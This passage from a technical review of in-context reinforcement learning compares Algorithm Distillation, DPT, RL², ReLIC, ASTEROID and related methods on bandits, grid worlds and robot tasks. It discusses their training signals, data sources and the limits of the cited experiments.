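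RL² probably did so badly partly because it had not learned the ideal policy for the rare tasks, which made up only 5% of its training. The objective alone probably does not explain the result. Suppose one arm always gives a reward and the others never do. An ideal return-maximiser tries the five odd arms first and then the even ones. When the good arm is even, this agent goes seven rounds without a reward on average, compared with 4.5 for an agent with no preference. Noisy rewards would slow both agents down, but 100 rounds should leave time to recover.

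If this interpretation is right, AD was robust because its source algorithm was UCB. An ideal imitator of an algorithm that favoured odd arms would favour them too. An ideal DPT trained on these tasks would also favour them, choosing an odd arm 95% of the time when its context is empty. The regret bound for DPT also becomes 19 times looser, because tasks with a good even arm are 19 times more common in testing than in training. The experiment therefore supports copying UCB in this situation, but it does not show that imitation is generally more robust than training on return.

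AD can also fail to reproduce UCB when an interruption separates it from its earlier history. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) trained AD on UCB recordings from 1,000 bandit tasks. After 50 pulls in each task, they inserted 50 steps of random actions with no reward, followed by another 50 pulls. On ordinary bandits, the trained transformers reproduced UCB well. But when the context was too short to reach back past the interruption, the transformer started exploring from scratch. A transformer with a longer context handled interruptions of 50 steps but did much worse with 100 or 200. Ma and colleagues' method, which compresses old history into a small memory, performed about as well as UCB throughout.

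### Hidden goals in grids and mazes

Laskin and colleagues also compared AD with RL² in places where the agent has to search for something. Besides Dark Room, they used these environments:

- **Dark Room (Hard)** is a 17-by-17 grid that gives a reward only once, when the agent reaches the goal.
- **Dark Key-to-Door** is a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible key and an invisible door. The agent must find the key first, and each find gives a reward of 1. There are 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them.
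- **Watermaze** is a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees as images. It must find a hidden platform, which can be anywhere in a continuous space.

The other Dark environments had as many A3C histories for training as Dark Room. Watermaze had 4,000 histories from DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for a billion steps and treated its final performance as an approximate upper limit for AD, because RL² can interact with the tasks during training and AD cannot. AD matched RL² in the Dark environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze.

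These figures measure the agents' final performance more than how efficiently they searched. Once an agent knows where the goal is, the best it can do is walk straight there, so a slow searcher and a fast one can finish with the same score. AD ran for 1,000 test episodes in the Dark environments and 160 in Watermaze. RL² had trained on trials of only ten and 30 episodes respectively, which reward finding the goal much sooner.

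The two methods also used different networks. AD used a transformer, while RL² used a recurrent network in the main experiments because its transformer version was less stable in Dark Room. AD could learn in context with a recurrent network, but it did consistently worse than with a transformer. Each method therefore used the network that suited it better, which is sensible for comparing the methods at their best but makes it harder to attribute the result to the training signal.

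Expert Distillation, the baseline trained only on recordings made after the source had learned the task, mostly failed here, as it had in the bandit. Its performance stayed flat or declined in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where episodes start at random positions and the agent sometimes begins near the key. Laskin and colleagues explain that an expert has no need to search, so the searching that a new task requires was outside the model's training distribution.

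They also started both imitators with a context taken from some stage of the source's learning, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert behaviour. Expert Distillation stayed at roughly the level of performance in its context. AD improved from every starting context until it was nearly optimal, and got there sooner when the context showed better performance. Since the two models use the same transformer and loss, the difference must come from the recordings they trained on. This experiment does not show whether AD learned the source's own learning rule or a shortcut with similar results.

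AD needed many training tasks and a long context to work. In Key-to-Door, models trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not learn in context, those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and the best models were trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks. Near-optimal learning also required contexts of two to four episodes.

In Dark Room (Hard), Laskin and colleagues got better results by adding label smoothing, which takes some of the target probability from the recorded action and spreads it equally over all actions. They used a smoothing strength of 0.2, at which an ideal imitator with five actions gives each one a probability of at least 4%. Some of AD's exploration in this room may therefore have come from the smoothing, and not only from copying A3C.

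### How AD came to need less data than its source

AD learned new tasks with far less experience than the algorithms it imitated. Much of this gain came from how Laskin and colleagues recorded the data. Their A3C source algorithm ran 100 actors, copies of the agent that act at the same time and share one set of weights. Every actor's experience updates those weights, so each actor improves much faster than it could from its own experience alone.

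Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately. If the source learns a task after 100 actors have each completed 50 episodes, it has used 5,000 episodes, but each saved history shows the whole improvement in 50. A transformer that reproduces such a history also needs about 50 episodes to learn the task.

Skipping episodes gave a similar gain with a single actor. The training data came from running A3C for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks. Keeping every tenth episode left histories of 200 episodes. A transformer trained on these shortened histories learned new tasks much faster than A3C did. A3C still reached a slightly higher final performance, but it trained a separate network for every task, while AD used one network with fixed weights.

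Skipping episodes works because algorithms like A3C change their behaviour only slightly with each update, while a transformer can make a larger change at once if its context already contains the useful reward. Without skipping, the imitator copies the source's slowness. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) points out that a source may need many updates to make full use of a discovery, and that its imitator learns to repeat the mistakes the source makes in the meantime.

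They also tested the In-Context Decision Transformer, a related imitator that predicts high-level decisions, each of which guides several actions. On a robotic pick-and-place task, it succeeded in 95% of tests when it learned from histories of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and in 17% when it learned from histories of SAC, another standard algorithm. Son and colleagues had not tuned SAC for these tasks, so the gap does not mean that SAC is a poor source in general, but it does show that an imitator can fail because its source was poorly set up.

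### DPT against AD and RL²

In 2023 Lee and colleagues compared DPT with AD and RL² in their ten-by-ten version of Dark Room. They trained on 80 of the 100 possible goals and held out the other 20 for testing. Starting with no data about a new task, DPT learned faster than AD over 40 episodes and reached a higher final return than RL². PPO, which had to learn each task from scratch by updating its weights, made no significant progress in that time. AD, DPT and RL² all did about as well on the held-out goals as on the training goals.

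A test with prepared contexts helps to explain DPT's advantage over AD. Lee and colleagues gave each model recordings of random movement, which had an average return of 1.1. With these, DPT achieved an average return of 61.5, and it went straight to the goal whenever the recording included a step onto it. AD did well with expert recordings, but it did worse than DPT with random ones because it learns to improve only gradually on the behaviour in its context.

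When PPO agents supplied both its interactions and its labels, DPT performed as well as the original DPT and better than AD. This is the fairest of their comparisons between the two methods, because both could learn from the same kind of data. However, AD's context was limited to 100 steps, exactly one episode, and Laskin and colleagues had found that AD needed two to four episodes to learn nearly optimally. DPT had the same limit, but it could locate the goal from a single rewarded step.

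DPT's lead over AD also varies between environments. Ma and colleagues found that DPT earned more reward than AD in Key-to-Door, where AD's source algorithm had learned poorly. But Son and colleagues compared AD, DPT and the In-Context Decision Transformer under the same conditions in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and a version of Dark Room with scrambled controls, and found that no method was best in all three.

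The comparison with RL² is weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues used one publicly available implementation, with a hidden layer of only 32 units, and trained it on trials of four episodes. They reported its performance after four episodes and DPT's after 40, so the final returns come from agents with very different amounts of experience. Training on 40-episode trials would have rewarded longer exploration, since the agent would have had more episodes in which to use what it found.

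The second environment, Miniworld, is a room with a differently coloured box in each corner. The agent sees small images and must find out which box gives a reward. DPT again learned more efficiently than AD and RL². But there are only four possible tasks, one for each box, and all four appeared in training. The agent has to recognise which of these it is facing, so the result does not show whether DPT can learn a new task.

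### Stronger return-trained transformers

Later work reversed the ranking of DPT and return-trained agents on these same tasks. *ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on reward using PPO. Training on long contexts is normally slow because the agent has to gather a whole sequence of episodes before each weight update. ReLIC makes several updates while the sequence is still growing. It also adds learned vectors that let the transformer ignore its context when nothing in it is useful. The results below include DPT's scores from Lee and colleagues' experiments.

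| Environment | Agent | Return in the first episode | Later return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | ReLIC | 32 | 89 after 10 episodes |
| Dark Room | DPT | below 2 | 75 after 39 episodes |
| Miniworld | ReLIC | 30 | 42 after 2 episodes |
| Miniworld | DPT | at most 10 | 42 after 14 episodes |

In Dark Room, an agent that already knew the goal would average a return of about 92 across all 100 goals, so ReLIC came close to the maximum. These results are evidence against concluding from the 2023 experiments that training on return is a poor way to learn such tasks.

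The timing of context updates explains the gap in the first episode more simply than the training signal does. DPT's context grows only between episodes, so during its first episode it could reach the goal, receive a reward and move on because the reward was not yet in its context. ReLIC's context grows at every step, so it can stop once it finds the goal. A perfect search that visits a new square at each step and then stays on the goal would average about 51 in the first episode. DPT could not have come close to this average, however well it had learned to predict the best action.

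The later gap is harder to explain this way, but the methods' setups also differed in other ways. ReLIC trained with a context of 512 steps, about five episodes of Dark Room, while DPT used 100. Elawady and colleagues also took the scores for DPT, AD and RL² from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods under the same conditions.

A harder test from the same work suggests why the older RL² baselines may have done badly. The agent had to find small objects in unfamiliar simulated houses, using images from its camera. ReLIC's success rate rose from 23% to 43% over 15 episodes in the same house. RL², which Elawady and colleagues also trained with PPO for 500 million steps, started at about 10% and did not improve. Both agents learned from reward, so the difference must lie in the networks and the training procedure.

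Even ReLIC needed a lot of training before it began to learn in context. After 157 million steps, its success rate still did not increase from one episode to the next, though it did after further training. A researcher who stopped training at that point could easily have concluded that training on return does not teach an agent to use its experience.

Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, extended return training to more varied tasks, including robotic manipulation and several video games at once. Ordinary losses depend on the size of the rewards, so games with large scores can dominate training. To avoid this, one version of AMAGO-2 learns by imitating selected actions from its own stored experience:

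$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{1}\!\left[\hat Q(h_t,a_t) > \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\hat Q(h_t,a')\right]\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the transformer's summary of the history, $\hat Q$ is an estimate of future return, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent copies a past action only if that action's estimated return is higher than the average for the actions the agent would choose now. Apart from the bracket, this is the same loss as in AD. But the actions to copy are selected by estimated return, and the histories are the agent's own, so its exploration still counts as return-trained. Grigsby and colleagues found that this kind of loss greatly improved results across their benchmarks. Their experiments test which loss works best for a return-trained transformer, and they do not settle how such an agent compares with AD or DPT.

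Son and colleagues list AD beside RL² on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. RL² succeeded in 100% of tests on reaching, 96% on pushing and 98% on pick-and-place, compared with 86%, 88% and 96% for AD. They took the RL² figures from a 2019 paper, and list a budget of 300 million steps for RL² and 200,000 for AD. The AD budget appears to count only steps taken on new tasks and not the source runs that produced its training data, so the two budgets do not show which method needs less experience overall.

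Imitators have also been scaled up in *Vintix II*, where Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a DPT model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks, from robot control to heating systems. Its normalised returns were 17% higher than those of their earlier AD-based model on unseen tasks with robotic hands, and 63% higher on unseen Meta-World tasks. The new model also had about three times as much training data and produced actions differently, so the gains cannot be attributed to DPT's labels alone. Both models received expert demonstrations of the new task, so the results measure how well they use information gathered by someone else and provide little evidence of how well they explore.

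Polubarov and colleagues left RL², AMAGO-2 and ReLIC out of their comparison because those methods learn by interacting with tasks, while theirs learns from a fixed dataset. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) notes that training through interaction takes far more resources than training on stored data, which also makes such comparisons harder to run. A fair test would give a large imitator and a large return-trained transformer the same tasks, the same context length and the same total number of interactions, including those used to make the imitator's recordings. None of the comparisons described here meets all of these conditions.

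## Experiments that vary the objective or the source of the histories

Narrower experiments can help separate the effect of the training signal from that of the training contexts. Some researchers train transformers with different objectives on the same recordings, and others keep the objective fixed and change who produced the histories in the context.

### Training on reward with AD's recordings

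Tarasov and colleagues built more than 150 datasets to compare AD with several methods that learn the value of each action, all using the same transformer. The grid datasets came from Dark Room and Key-to-Door, in rooms of up to 19 by 19 squares. Their source algorithm was a simple form of Q-learning, which keeps a value for every square and action and sometimes moves at random. The other datasets came from simulated robots that walk or run. The score was the area under the curve of test performance, as a fraction of an expert's, so an agent had to learn quickly and finish well to score highly.

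The simplest value learner, DQN, uses a loss like the one given earlier for learning values from recordings. CQL adds a term that guards against overrating actions the recordings do not contain:

$$L_{\text{CQL}} = L_{\text{DQN}} + \alpha\left(\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')} - Q(a)\right)$$

Here $a$ is the recorded action, and the sum runs over all available actions. If we exponentiate and normalise the values to get probabilities, the term in brackets is the negative logarithm of the recorded action's probability, which is AD's loss. CQL therefore combines value learning and imitation in proportions set by $\alpha$. The third method, IQL, estimates how good the better recorded actions are, so it never has to evaluate an unrecorded one.

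On goals outside the training data, CQL scored 28.8% higher than AD on average, IQL 23.7% higher and DQN 16.6% higher. In XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world whose rules change from task to task, all the methods had only about 1% of the available data. The value learners scored between 0.40 and 0.46, and AD scored 0.22.

The size of the gain depended on what the learning histories contained. Tarasov and colleagues cut the histories into thirds. On the earliest third, where the source was still mostly wandering, AD never scored above 0.4 and all the value learners did much better. On the last third, where the source was nearly expert, AD was competitive if the data covered many goals, while DQN did badly. The value learners also did better on average when the episodes were shuffled, which destroys the improvement that AD is supposed to copy.

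AD scored highest on the smallest datasets. With 20 training goals in the nine-by-nine room and one history for each, it scored about 0.3, CQL 0.25 and DQN less than 0.1. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that, with so little data, learning accurate values is harder than copying actions. When the agent saw the small room through camera images, AD averaged 0.30, CQL 0.32 and DQN 0.20, so the advantage of training on reward almost disappeared.

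The results on the robot datasets are similar. TD3, a value-based method for continuous actions, did worse than AD when it trained on reward alone, but better in most datasets when it was also penalized for straying from the recorded actions. So a learner that cannot try out actions itself seems to need some imitation to keep its value estimates accurate.

The value learners received two inputs that AD did not, the step number and a flag for the end of an episode. On nine Key-to-Door datasets, these inputs raised CQL's average score by about 7%, IQL's by 12% and DQN's by 35%, so they may account for part of the value learners' lead over AD. However, Tarasov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings for AD and only nine for CQL, which may have made CQL's lead smaller.

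These agents also probably did not learn to value information for its later use. Tarasov and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the two grid environments. Even at 0.9, a reward 20 steps away, the length of an episode in the small room, counts for only 12% of its size. A discovery that pays off in the next episode therefore adds little to an action's value. The gains more likely come from working out which recorded actions were good, which AD does not require.

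### Better targets without a reward objective

A transformer can also stop copying bad actions without training on reward. DPT did so when Lee and colleagues trained it on the same PPO recordings as AD, with 1,000 episodes per task. It outperformed AD, probably in part because its targets were the choices of the fully trained PPO agents, whereas AD's were the actions PPO took next. DPT's loss contained no estimate of return, although PPO had learned from reward.

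Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, try to get similar targets from mediocre recordings alone. Their Decision Importance Transformer predicts recorded actions, but the better ones count for more:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{h} \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat A(s_h,a_h)}{\eta}\right)\log T_\theta(a_h \mid s_h, D)$$

The advantage $\hat A$ is how much more return the recorded agent could expect after action $a_h$ than its average from the same state. Each task has too few recordings for a separate estimate, so two more transformers learn to estimate advantages across all the tasks. The constant $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favour good actions.

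Suppose the recorded agent takes a good action, with an advantage of 1.5, 25% of the time and a bad one, with an advantage of −0.5, the rest of the time. A plain imitator would also take the good action 25% of the time. With $\eta = 1$, the weights are about 4.48 and 0.61, and the ideal solution takes the good action 71% of the time.

In Dark Room, Dong and colleagues recorded an agent that mixed optimal and random moves and earned less than 30% of the best possible reward. A transformer trained to copy these moves, with all of them weighted equally, did poorly on new goals. The weighted version started below AD and DPT but overtook both within 40 episodes. It also beat AD in two robot tasks, even though AD trained on complete learning histories. DPT did better than the weighted version in the harder task, in which a robot arm has to reach a hidden position.

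This loss includes reward, but that probably does not teach the transformer to explore. The advantage depends on what the recorded agent would earn, and in Dark Room that agent never changed its behaviour in response to what it found. Gaining information therefore could not raise its return, so the loss gave actions no extra weight for being informative. AMAGO-2 has a similar loss but uses the learner's own future return, which can rise when the learner finds something out. Dong and colleagues' agent more likely explores by sampling uncertain predictions, as DPT does.

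The recordings also included some optimal moves, chosen with knowledge of the goal. The agent therefore tended to drift towards the goal, and its path showed the direction before any reward appeared. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs recorded behaviour that earns reasonable rewards, and think it very unlikely that a learner could find near-optimal actions from random recordings alone.

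Son and colleagues start instead from the observation that AD repeats its source's slow updates. In their method, Distillation for In-Context Planning, the transformer learns to predict both actions and their consequences. It can then simulate several possibilities before it acts, and act differently from the source. They found that this transformer needed significantly fewer interactions than imitators without planning. The learning histories evidently contain information about how tasks work that an imitator can learn but does not fully use when it only predicts the source's next action.

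### How a learner drifts away from its training contexts

All of these transformers trained on histories that some other agent had produced. In a new task, they have to work with histories of their own. An unusual early choice puts an unusual result into the context, which can lead to a worse choice, which makes the next context stranger still. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between two losses:

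$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{H \sim f}\left[\ell(\theta, H)\right], \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{H \sim \theta}\left[\ell(\theta, H)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the error in predicting the optimal actions. Training minimises $L_f$, the error on histories $H$ from a fixed rule $f$. Performance in a new task depends on $L$, the error on histories that the transformer itself produces. A low $L_f$ does not guarantee a low $L$, and nobody can collect the transformer's own histories before training, because they depend on the trained weights.

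Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, calculate how far this drift could go. Suppose a transformer trains on histories from posterior sampling and then departs from posterior sampling with probability $\epsilon$ per episode, as long as its context looks familiar. By the start of episode $k$ it has had $k-1$ chances to slip. If we assume the worst after any slip, the chance of an error in episode $k$ is at most $k\epsilon$. Over $K$ episodes the expected number of errors is then at most

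$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon K(K+1)}{2} = O(\epsilon K^2)$$

If the learner instead has an average error of $\epsilon$ on its own histories, the total error is $\epsilon K$. With an error rate of 1% and 40 episodes, the limit is 0.4 errors in this case and 8.2 in the previous one.

The quadratic figure is an upper bound, and a real learner may stay well below it, because an odd choice early in a search still yields evidence that a transformer trained on varied contexts may use well. The linear bound holds only if training has achieved low error on the learner's own histories. Both bounds apply to regret in excess of posterior sampling's, so a learner that meets the linear bound has at most posterior sampling's regret plus $O(\epsilon K)$.

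Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the histories by comparing their mixed training with training on a fixed rule's histories alone. They gave two transformers 130 rounds of training on 20-armed bandits. One switched to the mixture after 50 rounds, and from then on its regret on new tasks was clearly lower than the other's. The result was the same in linear bandits, in a stock-ordering problem, and with DPT's architecture in place of their own.

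This is the cleanest evidence that contexts matter, because the labels and the network were the same in both runs. Transformers did about equally well when 10%, 33% or 66% of the later histories came from the fixed rule, and did worse only at 90%. It also mattered little whether the outside histories came from UCB, from a rule that Wang and colleagues had designed, or from both.

Drift is less of a problem when outside histories already contain what the learner needs. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained one DPT model on PPO's histories and another on random walks, both with PPO's actions as labels. The model trained on random walks was only slightly worse, and in only some tests. A ten-by-ten room is small enough for random walks to reach the goal fairly often.

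Training a learner on its own histories also cannot make up for a loss that does not produce exploration. If the action is a number, such as a price, and the loss is the squared error, the ideal imitator always outputs the average of the prices that might be best, rather than sampling one of them. Wang and colleagues prove that in some pricing problems this imitator never finds out which market it faces, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Changing the histories would not help, because the ideal solution is the same for all of them. However, the transformers that Wang and colleagues trained did not get stuck this way, and they think that small errors in the networks' outputs caused the exploration.

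### ASTEROID

Bandits are convenient because every pull produces some evidence. In a long task, a random agent may never get near anything informative, in which case the transformer learns almost nothing from its history. Poddar and colleagues designed ASTEROID (Asymmetric Student Teacher Roll-Out In-context Distillation) for such tasks. It needs an expert that can see the hidden facts during training and a student that cannot.

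1. Train the student to copy the expert's paths without any context.
2. In round $k$ of training, draw a task and let the current student play it for $k$ episodes. These episodes become the context.
3. Let the expert play the same task. The expert's path supplies the situations in which the student must choose, and the expert's actions are the labels.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train the student on them with DPT's loss, and start the next round.

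The student's failed attempts stay in the context, but the student learns to predict only what the expert would do in a task where those attempts had failed.

Poddar and colleagues illustrate this with three doors, one of which is correct. After step 1, the student picks a door at random in every episode, because the expert's choices are split evenly among the three. In round 1 it plays one episode. If it tried door A and failed, the expert must go to B or C, so the student learns to pick between those two. If A was correct, the expert goes to A, and the student learns to return there. In round 2 the contexts contain two episodes. After failures at A and B, every label is C.

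The finished student finds the right door within three episodes and succeeds in two of the three on average, while the student from step 1 succeeds in one. The expert never searched in the training data. The student learned to search because the expert chose different doors in tasks that the student could not yet tell apart.

The student plays only $k$ episodes in round $k$ so that it never needs to use more past episodes than it has learned to use. A student that has only learned to use one past episode would not take the first failure into account on its third attempt, and might try door A again. Its histories would then contain repeats that the finished student would never produce.

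Copying whole paths matters as well. An older method, DAgger, also lets the student act and then asks the expert for the right action at every step the student took. In a corridor with a door ten steps to the left and another ten steps to the right, nothing in the student's history favours either side until it reaches a door, so half of the labels at each step are left and half are right. A student trained on these labels wanders back and forth and takes 100 steps on average to reach a door. An expert who starts left keeps going left, so a student that copies complete paths learns to stick with a guess and reaches a door in ten steps.

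Lee and colleagues needed the same device for their posterior-sampling theorem. In Poddar and colleagues' experiments, DAgger did even worse than copying the expert without learning from past attempts. This problem does not appear in bandits, because each pull is over in one step and there is no multi-step path to follow. Wang and colleagues could therefore label every step of the learner's own history without harm.

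In tasks that allow only one episode, such as finding and lifting a cube by touch, the student acts for part of the episode and the expert takes over from where the student left off. The handover moves later in the episode as training goes on, so the student learns to continue from longer searches.

### What ASTEROID achieved

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in 11 environments, including grids, mazes, a search for objects in simulated houses, and robot arms with limited sensing. They gave DPT and the other methods that learn from stored data at least as much data as ASTEROID received. With the same number of attempts at a new task, ASTEROID earned about twice the return of the alternatives.

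The difference was largest where movement was hard. In one task, a four-legged robot with eight joints had to find a hidden goal. ASTEROID succeeded in most attempts, while DPT and RL² had success rates near zero. Random joint movements barely move the robot, so DPT's contexts contained little evidence about where the goal was. RL² had to learn both to walk and to search from the same rare rewards.

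RL² learned to search a five-by-five Dark Room about as well as ASTEROID. This suggests that it struggled in larger tasks because it found too little reward to learn from, not because of the reward objective itself. RL² was also a fairly weak baseline. Poddar and colleagues did not include ReLIC, which had nearly reached the best possible return in a ten-by-ten room.

On the robot arm tasks, ASTEROID reportedly needed about one hundredth as many interaction steps as reinforcement learning. In one task, the arm has to find a peg on a table and put it in a hole, seeing only through a camera on its wrist. ASTEROID succeeded in about 78% of attempts. A policy that learned the same task from reward reached about 10% after 100 million steps, which took roughly four days.

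The factor of 100 depends on what one counts. ASTEROID's training run for the peg task used about 16,000 episodes. If these lasted 240 steps, like the test episodes, they come to about 4 million steps, or one twenty-fifth of the 100 million. The larger factor presumably compares the steps needed to reach the same success rate. It also appears to leave out the training of the expert, which learned from reward in about eight hours and was given the positions of the peg and the hole. So reward taught the expert to insert a peg in a version of the task that required no search, and imitation then taught the student to search.

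Poddar and colleagues also gave the peg task to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. A coding agent running the model first built its tools, with access to the simulator and the expert. It collected three demonstrations, trained a system to recognise objects, and tuned the instructions. During the test, the model used the camera images to write a short program for each part of the task. It succeeded in about 50% of attempts, compared with 78% for ASTEROID.

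The results only weakly support their conclusion that frontier models still lack the ability to explore from context. When both could see everything, Claude succeeded in about 65% of attempts and the expert in about 90%, a gap of 25 points even though no search was needed. With only the wrist camera, Claude trailed ASTEROID by 28 points, so most of its disadvantage seems to lie in controlling the arm. A fairer test of exploration would give the language model the expert's insertion skill, so that it only had to search.

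The method also worked on a real robot arm. With its cameras off and no sense of touch, the arm had to find a cube by closing its gripper in different places. ASTEROID raised success by 40% over a plain copy of the expert, although each had only ten trials. It performed worse on goals far from those in training. In a simple navigation task, its return fell from 0.99 of the best possible to 0.41 when the goal distance increased from 0.7 to 1.0.

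Poddar and colleagues say the method's main requirement is an expert. A route planner can fill that role in a maze or a grid, but many tasks have no such expert and no simulator that reveals the hidden facts. The researchers also point out that the student can gather information only through behaviour that the expert shows. The arm in the peg task can search well because its camera moves with its hand, so it looks at a possible location by reaching towards it. If the arm had to press a button to switch on a light, the student would not learn to do so, for the same reason that an ideal DPT never reads the sign in the earlier example of ten doors.

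### How much is due to the signal

The results of these experiments are fairly consistent with one another, but they do not show how much each cause contributes. Nobody has yet trained one network on the same tasks with every combination of signal and histories, and ASTEROID and DPT differ in the situations in which the student must choose as well as in the contexts.

In small rooms, where almost any history contains useful evidence, the training target matters more than who produced the history. AD does worse there because it learns to repeat its source's mistakes. Training on reward helps, but so does training on the choices of a finished agent or giving more weight to the better recorded actions. Much of the apparent advantage of reward over imitation therefore comes from learning good actions rather than copying whatever the source did.

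In long tasks, the contexts seem to matter more. DPT and ASTEROID both imitate an expert with the same loss, but DPT fails completely with the four-legged robot while ASTEROID succeeds. DPT's failure in such a task is therefore poor evidence that imitation cannot teach exploration. RL² already trains on its own histories, so when it fails, the more likely cause is that it rarely receives a reward.

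The reward signal is needed only to teach exploration that no informed expert would demonstrate, such as switching on the light or reading the sign. ASTEROID would not learn either of these by training on more of its own histories. Its test tasks seem to require little such exploration, because in most of them the agent looks for the goal and goes to it in the same movement.

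## What imitators have learned and how far it carries

### A rule that would be enough for Dark Room

Once an AD transformer has found the goal in Dark Room, it goes back there in every later episode. An early objection to AD is that this doesn't require a general ability to learn from reward. A transformer would behave the same way if it had only learned to go to the square where a reward appeared in its context, and to wander more or less at random if there was no reward. The 81 possible tasks differ only in where the goal is, so this rule works for all of them, including goals that never appeared in training, but it would be useless for almost any other kind of task.

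If the objection is right, success in Dark Room is poor evidence that AD produces a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that runs a learning or search process of its own. The network would be following a fixed strategy with only one unknown, the location of the goal.

The objection could also explain why Expert Distillation, the baseline trained only on experts, fails. An expert reaches the goal in nearly every recorded episode, so a network trained on these recordings never learns how to respond when no reward comes. It would probably walk to some goal from its training data and do the same in every later episode. If so, Expert Distillation's failure does not show that AD learned anything more sophisticated than the simple rule.

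The rule fits DPT better than AD, because DPT can go straight to the goal after a single rewarded step, while AD improves only gradually. An AD transformer seems to match the skill shown in its context, and acts more clumsily the more its recent episodes resemble those from the start of training.

If an AD transformer trained only on Dark Room learned a very different task by trial and error, such as collecting keys and opening boxes, that would be strong evidence against the objection.

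### Bandits, keys and unfamiliar rooms

When the bandit's good arms changed from odd to even, AD could not rely on positions remembered from training, but it still did nearly as well as UCB. It must have learned to compare arms by their past rewards, whatever their position. But UCB is a one-line formula, and the test was still a ten-armed bandit like those in training. The result shows that AD can copy a rule that works for any arm, but it does not show that AD has a method for learning new kinds of task.

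Key-to-Door also goes only slightly beyond the simple rule, because an agent can solve it by remembering two rewarded places and visiting them in order. The AD models tested on it had trained on other key-and-door tasks, so it was not the kind of test described above either.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to that test. They used MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds in which the agent sees only a seven-by-seven area. They trained transformers on six types of task, such as crossing a room with lava or walls in the way, or picking up a key and unlocking a door, and tested them on four types absent from training. The table gives success rates, with average return per episode in brackets.

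| Unseen task type | AD | DPT |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 6×6 | 90% (0.45) | 0% (0.00) |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 100% (0.44) | 0% (0.00) |
| Four connected rooms | 75% (0.11) | 25% (0.23) |
| Larger lava room | 100% (0.64) | 0% (0.00) |

In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. AD's success at this task is evidence that it can do more than return to a remembered place. However, the training tasks included keys, locked doors and green squares, so the agent had to combine familiar skills instead of discovering new ones. On new layouts of the training task types, AD's average return over all its episodes was nearly as high as its return in the last one. In one type of walled room, for example, the two were 0.93 and 0.94 respectively. AD evidently had most of its skill from the start and little left to learn by trial and error.

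DPT's scores of zero on DoorKey are weak evidence of how well it generalises, because it also failed on task types from its training. In two kinds of room with walls, DPT's success rates were 0% and 5%, while AD's were 100% in both.

Zhang and colleagues also developed a method of their own, CV-ICRL, which provides evidence that imitators match their skill to their context. They trained a transformer on the learning histories of PPO, as in AD, but added to each step the average return of the version of PPO that had produced it. The transformer learns to predict both the action and this number:

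$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t) + \lambda\left(v_\theta(s_t, C_t) - \hat J_k\right)^2$$

Here $\hat J_k$ is the average return of the $k$-th saved version of PPO, $v_\theta$ is the transformer's estimate of it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the estimate. In a new task, the transformer's own estimates go into its context. In MiniGrid, Zhang and colleagues always used the highest estimate so far, so a bad episode could not lower the value in the context.

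When they replaced the number with zero, the average return in one type of walled room fell from 0.94 to 0.09. In the training data, values near zero accompanied the actions of a PPO agent that earned almost nothing, and the transformer apparently began to imitate such an agent. Training also never included a context full of zeros despite regular rewards, which may have contributed to the drop. Such imitation could also explain why Zhang and colleagues found that, after an unlucky episode in Dark Room, AD often kept doing badly for several more, as if it had gone back to an earlier stage of learning.

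### Testing whether DPT is a posterior sampler

In theory, an ideal DPT is a posterior sampler, which would make it much more than a memory for rewarded places. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained models behave this way in bandits. They use a broad definition, under which a model is a posterior sampler if some prior and some rule $K$ exist such that

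$$\pi(a \mid D) = \int K(a \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

$\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the task, $p(\theta \mid D)$ for their probability given the data $D$, and $K(a \mid \theta)$ for how often the model would choose arm $a$ if it knew $\theta$. If $K$ always picks the best arm, this is Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that every model of this form must meet.

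**Sufficient-statistic invariance** means the model ignores details of the data that carry no information about the task. In an ordinary bandit with a known level of noise, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm matter. An arm that paid 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 should look as good as one that paid 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the order of the pulls should make no difference. Chen and colleagues changed contexts in two ways that preserve these totals. They either sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward or replaced each arm's rewards with its average plus random noise that cancelled out. They checked over 5,000 bandits whether the average probability of choosing each arm had changed.

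**The martingale property** means that a model cannot expect to change its mind in a particular direction. Suppose it now chooses arm A with probability 0.6. After 100 imagined rounds, generated from its own predictions, that probability might be 0.9 or 0.2, but the average over many imagined futures must still be 0.6:

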